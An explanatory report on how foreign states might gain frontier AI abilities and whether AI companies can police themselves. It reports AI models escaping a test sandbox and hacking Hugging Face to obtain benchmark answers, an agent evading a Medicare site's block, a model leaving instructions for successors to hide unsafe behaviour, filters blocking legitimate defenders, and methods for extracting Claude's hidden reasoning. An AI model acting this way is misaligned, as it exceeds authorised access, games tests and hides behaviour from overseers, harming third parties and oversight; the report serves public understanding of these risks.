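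All of this research could lead to a medicine as well as a weapon. Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026) quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying that nobody was announcing a wish to kill everybody like a comic-book villain. It also describes a more explicit case, in which someone tried to get Google's Gemini to provide a complete guide to making weaponised biological agents. Anthropic argues that people who state their aims so openly are often not very sophisticated. A capable state programme would look like ordinary science, and its own researchers might not know its purpose.

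Anthropic says the cases are evidence of state-linked researchers repeatedly evading its access controls, "not of the imminence of biological threats." It searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Nobody has shown that a model's help led to a biological weapon. How far most of the experiments went is also unclear, although Anthropic infers that the chikungunya work had moved beyond a proposal. Outside biologists cannot check the company's estimates of uplift because it withheld the agents and techniques. Anthropic argues from the cases that companies should offer advanced biological abilities only to vetted users. It already planned to sell access that way, but the cases support its argument, since filters that check only the request often cannot distinguish a vaccine project from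 a weapons project.

### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, discovered that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. It reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models. Investigators had to go through more than 17,000 recorded events.

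Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruder was a group of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests and was testing them on ExploitGym, a simulated hacking benchmark in Epoch's index. The models escaped from the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

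Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the break-in to law enforcement. OpenAI shut down the prototype and accepted that tighter controls would slow its research. OpenAI also found that the models had used accounts on four other services. Fortune (2026) called the episode the first significant autonomous AI hack. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* was more measured, describing the intruder's speed and autonomy as new but its individual moves as familiar.

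The incident partly answers the question the British testers left open. The models got through the working systems of two technology companies, one of them OpenAI, though it is hard to say how well defended those systems were. But the models ran without the safeguards a paying customer would meet, so the incident is better evidence of what a thief could do with stolen weights than of what a foreign subscriber could do through a chat window.

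The incident also showed that safeguards can hinder defenders. When Hugging Face's staff asked hosted frontier models to analyse the attack, the models' filters blocked the requests because the evidence looked like an attack in progress. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines.

A less dramatic break-in had already happened in June, when an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got into non-public files on a statistics website run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reported that the site had blocked the agent, but it found a way around the block. The website held aggregated data on healthcare use, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Three other government health websites may have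 been affected. OpenAI did not tell the government until September.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach unacceptable but later described it as minor, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, saw it as a significant escalation. His view has some support, even though the stolen data was mundane, because the agent in Australia had been given a research task. In the ExploitGym test, OpenAI had asked its models to hack something, though only inside the test environment.

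The political consequences were larger than the damage. The Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including mandatory reporting of such incidents. It also plans a regulator that can evaluate models and penalise companies, under legislation due in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed that their agents also got into external systems.

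These incidents support rules about how companies test and contain their models, but they offer very little support for restricting foreign access. The victims of the Medicare breach were Australian, and Albanese said there was "no suggestion of foreign actors" in it, according to The Indian Express' *An OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website. Why does it matter?* The Hugging Face intrusion began with an American company's internal test.

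### How much harm follows from the ability?

Sceptics argue that if models were this good at hacking, we would expect a wave of successful attacks. Epoch AI reports that they made this point about GPT-5.5. The model matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks, but its release led to no catastrophe.

That is only partly reassuring, because the finished version of Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting flaws, and only selected companies could use it. Epoch expected that if such abilities became widely available, companies would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. But the jump in recorded vulnerabilities does not itself measure harm. Most of these flaws were presumably in the software before AI found them, and somebody can fix a flaw once a defender has recorded it.

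Attackers often don't need a new software flaw because there are easier ways in. The Russian group relied mainly on phishing, and the ShinyHunters affiliates on stolen credentials. Anthropic thinks commentators focus too much on AI-written exploits and too little on how AI speeds up every other part of an operation. If that is right, the damage from attacks could grow even if attackers exploited no more software flaws than before.

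Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said that the time between someone detecting a flaw and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, HeadTopics reported. A politician's round number is a poor basis for policy, but even a much smaller fall would leave many organisations unable to install a fix in time.

Defenders have the same models as attackers, and often better ones. Palo Alto Networks, a security company in Project Glasswing, said frontier models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Hugging Face caught its intruder with the help of AI and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days.

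Software flaws take longer to fix than to find. A maintainer has to confirm each report, write a repair and check that it breaks nothing else, and then users have to install it. Replacing encryption takes longer still. A White House order of June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum methods, with tighter deadlines for the most important systems, according to Engadget. Coin Insider reports that some encryption built into hardware is difficult or impossible to replace once the equipment is in use.

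Defenders were given Mythos Preview first so that they could fix the flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Based on Epoch's trend, they had about seven months. A large software company can fix a lot in that time, but each machine remains vulnerable until its owner installs the fixes.

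## How can a foreign state obtain a frontier model or its abilities?

How long defenders keep a head start depends on how quickly other governments get the same abilities. A state can use an American model through an account, copy some of its abilities by distillation, steal its weights, or recruit someone inside the company. It can also train its own model on chips it has bought, smuggled or rented, or download an open-weight model. Most of the public evidence concerns Chinese companies, and it is often unclear how much the Chinese government directs them.

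### Using the hosted service

The cheapest route is to open an account, which gives the state the model's answers for the price of a subscription until the developer notices and bans the user. Anthropic does not serve China, Russia or Iran, so users there disguise their location or buy access from a reseller. Russian spies and Chinese police both used Claude this way.

Misuse that looks like ordinary office work is especially hard to catch. Anthropic describes a self-identified procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to find middlemen in China and Hong Kong for European goods, including German magnetometers. Briefings to the manager's director described the scheme as a way around European trade controls. But most of the requests were for price quotes, supplier searches and tender documents, which a filter that checks each request separately would probably not block.

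Bans don't last long either. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a reseller platform that served virologists in countries where Anthropic does not operate. The operator returned within days and was using subscriptions registered to new identities within weeks.

The user of a hosted model also gives up secrecy, because the American company can see what the user types. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude. One customer, whom Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese military, believed that Moonshot's Kimi model was analysing footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, but the footage went to Anthropic. Requests forwarded by DeepSeek exposed working credentials for a Russian government database. A careful intelligence service would therefore want a model it can run on its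 own machines.

Account checks and filters are the main controls on this route. An order to exclude all foreign nationals adds little, because these users were already lying about their location.

### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. From Anthropic's accounts, a covert campaign against someone else's model goes roughly like this:

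1. The lab gets access through a proxy service, which opens thousands of accounts with false identities, stolen payment cards or stolen API keys. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the lab's traffic with unrelated customers' requests.
2. The lab sends prompts aimed at the skills it wants, such as coding or using software tools. One such prompt looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it, all aimed at the same skill, do not.
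3. It saves the answers and, if it can, the teacher's reasoning, which shows the student how to work through a problem.
4. It cleans the collection and discards poor answers, sometimes using the teacher as the judge.
5. It trains the student. In supervised fine-tuning, the lab adjusts the student's weights so that the teacher's answer to each prompt becomes more probable, word by word. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts tasks itself, and the teacher's grades can determine which attempts the lab rewards.

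Developers try hardest to protect a model's reasoning. Claude gives users a summary of it, along with a "thinking signature", a reference that Anthropic's servers use to look up the full version later in a conversation. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning. It says Alibaba used a simpler method, adding a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. Another lab, which Anthropic does not name, sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting the reasoning, and then used the tricks that worked in a larger campaign.

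### The accusations against Chinese laboratories

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. Anthropic traced the campaigns through internet addresses and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

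OpenAI made a similar complaint that month, telling the House select committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. In written testimony to the same committee, Yusuf Mahmood quoted OpenAI's description of "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" for copying American models.

Anthropic then accused Alibaba in a letter to two senators dated 10 June. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* gives the figures as more than 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese labs, and it published counts for five of them:

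| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | What Anthropic alleges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Extracted Claude's reasoning to train its Qwen models |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | Forwarded customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the exchanges for training |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Forwarded customers' requests and extracted Claude's reasoning |
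| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Copied Claude's reasoning, then used Claude to clean it |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Replayed its own users' conversations through Claude |

The other two were SenseTime, which allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax, which allegedly set up its own proxy service behind a shell company.

These counts are a poor measure of how much ability the labs copied. They cover periods of different lengths, and some of the traffic was not training material. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

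The US government also made this accusation in April. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, wrote that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In July he alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). Researchers quickly objected that there was no evidence for the claim, and some pointed to technical innovations in Moonshot's Kimi K3 (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026).

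Anthropic's September account supports Kratsios's claim only in part. It describes Moonshot copying from Anthropic's Opus models, and the only attempt to copy Fable it describes is Zhipu's. The timing also casts doubt on his claim. Fable had been on sale for less than a month in total when he spoke, because the June order had taken it offline for 18 days. MiniMax's quick switch in February shows that a lab can start copying a new model almost at once, but the lab must still turn the data it collects into a finished model.

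On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the government's cyber defence agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Five of the six are also on Anthropic's list. The agencies believe the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop reports that they also called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". But the published figures do not show how much of China's progress comes from distillation (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026), so outsiders cannot check the claim about strategy.

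### What the accused say

The companies have said very little. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September accusation, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not reply to requests for comment, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*.

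In July, the Chinese government rejected the US claim about Moonshot and insisted that China's AI sector had made its progress independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Its commerce ministry responded to the joint advisory a day after it appeared. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the ministry called distillation a neutral technique used by companies everywhere and said American developers had themselves distilled Chinese models. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

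*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, as calling the accusation against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Less than three months later, SenseTime was accused too.

The charge of double standards has some force. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for training Claude on song lyrics without a licence, and Anthropic says the training was fair use. Anthropic also has commercial reasons to complain, since it is preparing to go public and cheaper copies could undercut it. But defending the technique does not answer the allegations about fake accounts and stolen payment cards.

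### What copying is worth, and whether anyone can stop it

80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit concerned about AI risk, reports that China's best models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. Researchers would expect a lag of about 13 months, given how little computing power China has. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that distillation closes roughly half the gap, which would be like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

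On those figures, distillation accounts for the whole difference between 13 months and six and a half, and clever engineering for none of it. The estimate is probably too high, since 80,000 Hours itself credits DeepSeek with getting unusually good results from few chips. If distillation accounted for only half of the difference, it would still save China about three months.

A distilled student may also be more dangerous than its teacher, because training on the teacher's answers does not transfer its safeguards. Anthropic says it found in experiments that distillation can help a student gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. If this holds for other models, a developer cannot prevent students from gaining these abilities by blocking only the dangerous topics.

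Developers can make copying harder. When Anthropic suspects an account of reselling Claude or operating from an unsupported country, it can demand proof of identity. It has also made Claude's hidden reasoning harder to extract. EconoTimes reports that, according to Anthropic's early results in October, these measures reduced the data distillers could harvest by 90% to 99%. Some legitimate developers had to update their software, and the filters could block up to 0.1% of harmless requests. If the reduction lasts, it far outweighs these drawbacks.

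The protection from safeguards may not last, because a lab blocked by one model can switch to another. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills and gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker. Protection therefore depends partly on the least careful developer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation attempts, and Anthropic has asked Congress to make sharing easier because it believes antitrust rules get in the way. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* is pessimistic about efforts to stop distillation.

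### Stealing the weights

Stealing a model's weights gives a state much more than distillation does. The state gets the entire model, can remove its safeguards by retraining, and can use it without an American company monitoring that use. It could also steal a model that is not on general sale. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public cannot use, so a thief might be the first hostile user of such a model.

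A foreign state would need a serious intelligence operation to steal a frontier model's weights, and then enough advanced chips to run the model. There is no publicly documented case of a foreign state stealing the weights of an American frontier model. Mahmood nevertheless told Congress that Chinese methods tend to escalate, and that at their most extreme they would have substantial support from China's security services. The July break-in at Hugging Face showed that AI agents can now do some of the hacking such an operation would need.

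A licence requirement stops a developer from sending model weights abroad, but only the company's own security can prevent their theft.

### Insiders

An insider can get past most of the controls that keep outsiders away, so a foreign state needs only one employee who is willing to help or frightened into it. That employee might copy the model's weights or pass on training methods, research plans or the location of a weak point in the network.

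In January 2026 a court convicted a former Google software engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. This is the clearest public case, though it involved documents rather than a model.

The other case is so far only an allegation. According to Mint, police arrested an OpenAI engineer in early October after he allegedly hid a custom-built audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Prosecutors say he had researched how to build the device and where to put it. Searches of his home and electronic devices reportedly found similar components and photographs of other parts of the office, including a second room used for sensitive meetings. OpenAI dismissed him after the arrest. As Mint describes the charges, prosecutors have not accused him of working for any government.

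Insiders include contractors, whom a foreign intelligence service might find much easier to recruit than senior researchers. In April, Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key and had used models outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route was open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them, with no filters blocking biology requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, but the report came from an outsider.

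### Should AI companies vet or exclude foreign staff?

Amy Kremer of Humans First wants closer scrutiny of foreign employees, and her group's platform includes visa restrictions. The case for acting is reasonable, because staff at AI companies hold information that foreign governments would pay for, and a government can threaten a foreign employee's family at home, which it cannot do to most Americans' families. Defence contractors already check people before giving them secrets.

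But the demand could mean any of several policies. A company could run background checks on everyone who can reach the weights or the most sensitive research. The government could require a licence before foreign persons receive controlled technology. Or it could keep foreign researchers out of the companies, through visa rules or a ban on hiring them.

A licensing rule would not have covered the accused OpenAI engineer, who is a lawful permanent resident. It also would not cover everything Kremer worries about, since the identity of a company's partners is not legally technology. The rules fit best where an employee handles the weights directly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says this is probably a release of technology.

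Kremer has also called for scrutiny of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over his contacts with an executive at Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies considered the Megaspeed executive a Chinese asset. Nvidia said the contacts were not unusual and that customers like Megaspeed receive only ordinary business information. A rule about foreign engineers would not apply to these contacts.

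Excluding foreigners would cover more people, but it could deprive American companies of a lot of talent. According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and a growing number are staying there to work. EconoTimes reports that a Carnegie Endowment analysis looked at authors at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found that 41% of its sample worked in China and 34% in the United States.

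Neither figure measures the share of American AI researchers who were born abroad, or how much harm losing them would do. Anyone proposing exclusion should provide both. An exclusion rule could also harm security directly, because the researchers it pushed out would still know American methods, and Chinese labs would want to hire some of them.

Checks based on a person's access look better than checks based on nationality. They would apply equally to a foreign engineer, a green-card holder, an American with debts and a contractor at a labelling company. Companies can also limit how many people can copy the weights, log what those people do, and search conference rooms for microphones. These measures cost money and annoy staff, but they don't require a company to give up good researchers.

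### Training a model on bought, smuggled or rented chips

A state that trains its own model fully controls it, and nobody abroad can switch it off. Training one takes researchers, data and many advanced chips. DeepSeek said it trained the model that made it famous for about $5.6 million, while OpenAI spent more than $100 million on GPT-4. OpenAI suspects DeepSeek of using its data without permission, so copying may partly explain the low cost.

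What China lacks most is chips. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China and makes about 50 times as much. US and Dutch export controls keep the most advanced chip-making machines out of China, and China cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Even so, American chips will supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027.

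Some of those chips arrive legally. In January the US government approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, though the Chinese government told its companies to hold off on buying them to protect Chinese chipmakers. Chinese firms also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026, mostly gaming and design models, which fall just under the export limits.

Other chips are smuggled. One network replaced the Nvidia labels on top AI chips with those of an invented brand, and moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth. Enforcement can reduce smuggling. After the United States threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

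Renting computing power is the largest channel. Tencent has a deal with the American company Oracle for top chips, and ByteDance runs a cluster in Norway. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model.

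Export rules did not stop such rentals. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule targets them, but it is too new to judge. Anthropic argues that chip limits also restrain distillation, since large-scale copying requires advanced chips too. Anthropic would benefit from weaker Chinese rivals, but its point about computing power seems right.

### Downloading an open-weight model

A state without an AI industry can download the full weights of a published model for free, and its only real cost is the chips to run it. Most leading Chinese companies publish their best models, so Russia or Iran can get one about as easily as anyone else.

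According to 80,000 Hours, these models are popular around the world, including in the United States. Some Chinese models are also good at hacking. Mint cites tests by the security firm Irregular in which a Z.ai model carried out complex cyberattacks in controlled simulations. In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored safety instructions.

Limits on access to American models therefore cannot keep a given ability from hostile states permanently, but they can delay it by roughly the time Chinese models lag behind American ones. If the six-and-a-half-month average holds for hacking, a Chinese equivalent of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, was due around late October. The average may understate the lag, since a model trained on another model's answers can do well on familiar tests and worse on new problems. It also leaves out the stronger models that American companies have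 not released.

The delay helps only if defenders use it, and it applies only to the newest abilities. A rule that blocks foreign access to an older American model achieves very little when an equally good one is free to download.

Still, some hostile users choose hosted American models over open ones. The Russian hackers used Claude although they could have run a Chinese model unmonitored. If Anthropic is right, Moonshot and DeepSeek sent their own customers' questions to Claude. Hosted American models evidently give these users an advantage, which they lose when they are blocked. This supports careful account checks and good filters on the strongest models. It also supports measures against distillation, which would otherwise help open models catch up sooner.

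### Routes and controls

| Route | Account checks | Safeguards on the model | Company security and staff checks | Limits on chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted use | Stop careless users; resellers get round them | Block dangerous requests but miss ordinary-looking ones | Protect against stolen keys | No effect |
| Distillation | Slow it down; new accounts replace banned ones | Sharply reduce the harvest, on Anthropic's figures | Little effect | Limit the training of the copy |
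| Theft of weights | No effect | No lasting effect; the thief can retrain the model | Main defence | Limit use of the stolen model |
| Insiders | Little effect | Little effect | Main defence, if checks follow access and not nationality | Limit use of stolen weights, but not of stolen plans |
| Open-weight download | No effect | Little effect; the user can retrain the model | No effect | Limit use at scale |
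| Own training | No effect | No effect | No effect | Main control, which smuggling and renting weaken |

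## Can AI companies be trusted to police themselves?

AI companies run most of the controls that keep frontier models out of hostile hands. They check accounts, write the filters, guard the weights and decide when a model is ready for sale, and US federal law sets hardly any standards for how they do it. Humans First told Trump in May that the companies could not be trusted with this job. But after meeting the companies' leaders in September, Trump told reporters, "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*.

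### The case against trusting them

One can distrust AI companies without thinking that anyone in them is dishonest, because a developer collects the revenue from a release while the losses from an attack fall mostly on other people. Suppose, for illustration, that delaying a model for more tests would cost its developer $1 billion, and that releasing it now carries a 1% chance of an attack that does $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so the public should want the delay. But if lawsuits and lost customers could cost the developer at most $50 billion, its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion, and it does better by releasing. The same problem arises whenever an attack could do far more damage than the company could pay for.

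The company also decides how much risk is acceptable, and it can change that decision. In 2023 Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorts models into safety levels and requires stronger protections at each level. It promised to define level 4 by the time it had a level 3 model. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections in May 2025 without the detailed warning-sign tests for level 4 that it had originally promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that a later revision had changed how the levels worked, and that the current policy did contain thresholds for level 4. Its website showed the change only in a marked-up PDF, not in the main list of revisions. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a much bigger pledge, to halt development if it could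 not control the risks.

When something goes wrong, the public usually hears about it late. OpenAI didn't tell the Australian government about a June break-in until September. That month, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents between them, according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). Most of these may be trivial, but only the two companies can know.

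Outside experts could correct for these problems if they saw enough, but they have to ask the companies for access. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues found that external evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which makes their tests less rigorous and their conclusions less certain.

### The case for self-governance

A developer knows things about its model that outsiders cannot easily find out. While training GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI discovered that the model had begun leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. OpenAI published the finding itself, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions it. A government tester who received the finished model a month before release might never have seen those instructions.

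Companies can also act more quickly than Congress, which seldom passes a technical law within five months. Amodei called for independent evaluators inside AI companies on 12 September, and by 15 October six evaluators had desks at Anthropic.

Defenders of self-governance also point to reputation and liability. Banks and hospitals will not keep buying from a developer that loses control of its models, and a developer that hopes to go public has a lot to lose. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The prospect of such suits gives companies a reason to be careful without regulators having to write technical rules.

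Liability works best when the victim can trace the harm. Hugging Face, for example, had records of every step its intruder took. Russian hackers copied a drone-parts maker's mailboxes, but the company would struggle to prove what Claude had contributed to the operation. If a model helped a state build a weapon, the victims might never learn that the model was involved. Liability therefore deters accidents better than it deters the misuse that most worries national security officials.

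Finally, a company can rewrite its rules as fast as its models change. A safety law passed in 2023 would probably have relied on tests that today's models pass easily, and officials might still be enforcing it. Anthropic's reply to Obsolete was reasonable in that respect, since a company should revise its policy when it learns more about risk. But a company that can tighten a rule overnight can also loosen it, and it has the most to gain from doing so when a rival is about to release a better model.

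### How did the companies behave in 2026?

Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview is the best-known example of restraint. The company held back a product it could have sold, though no law required it to. But two months later it put Fable 5, whose underlying model is modestly better at hacking, on general sale with filters. A careful company might do that after improving its safeguards, but so might a company that wanted to stop losing sales.

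Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had intended to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and says stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

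OpenAI's decision is good evidence that self-governance can work, because an internal test stopped a commercial release close to its planned date and found a fault that outsiders might have missed. The timing weakens this evidence somewhat. OpenAI made the decision about two months after disclosing the Hugging Face break-in, while politicians were debating new rules, so fear of regulation may have influenced the decision. The evidence is also selective, because the public hears about the models that companies hold back and then announce. If a model failed an internal test and went on sale anyway, perhaps only employees would know.

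The failures are easier to document. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI designed and ran. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) that outside testers had found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own agents.

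These incidents happened because the companies were not good enough at containing their own models. Commercial greed does not explain them very well, since no company wanted its models to hack a stranger and each had strong reasons to prevent it. Someone who completely trusts Anthropic's or OpenAI's intentions could still conclude that the company needs outside inspection, as a well-meaning airline does.

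European officials may be the first to judge these episodes under a binding law. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models. Since August the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

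The Act may not apply. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) that some lawyers think its research exemption covers internal testing. If they are right, Europe's main AI law does not apply to the activity that went wrong. Opening investigations would be little evidence of the companies' guilt, since the Commission would open them to find out what happened.

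### Evaluators inside the building

Some companies have begun to let outsiders check their work from within. In an early example in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the nonprofit METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited written reasoning. METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, except where noted, the companies had not redacted anything that mattered to its conclusions. Readers cannot see the redacted passages, but they can at least rely on METR's word about them.

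An embedded evaluator works inside the company, ideally with about the same access as an employee. Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. An evaluator can review that material and tell the public what it implies. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

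Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Clubic reports that Anthropic worries the architecture could leak because METR also works with other companies, but that Anthropic will generally try to share details where the stakes justify it. METR keeps the team separate from its researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

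OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, and gave each a narrower job:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, has a team of six for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out its questions, which include whether training rewards such behaviour and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.
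- METR will carry out two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, to see how well they capture deception, manipulation and cheating, as it explains in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training. It will publish findings, but ITPro reports that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

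The terms differ in ways that affect how much a reader should trust the results.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Agreed questions, which differ for each assessor |
| Withheld | Customer data, legal advice, model architecture | In Apollo's case, anything outside the agreed models, claims and periods, and some material for security or commercial reasons |
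| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo may talk to staff whom OpenAI has approved, and may suggest others |
| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors reach and publish their own conclusions |
| Redaction and delay | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can object in public | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay; Apollo can explain the limits on its work |

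OpenAI's terms include one useful protection, a commitment not to withhold evidence from Apollo just because it looks bad. OpenAI may still withhold material if sharing it would be insecure, technically impossible or commercially damaging, and outsiders cannot easily check which reason applied.

In September Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, thinks OpenAI's programme falls well short of that. She told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would probably deter employees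 from raising concerns.

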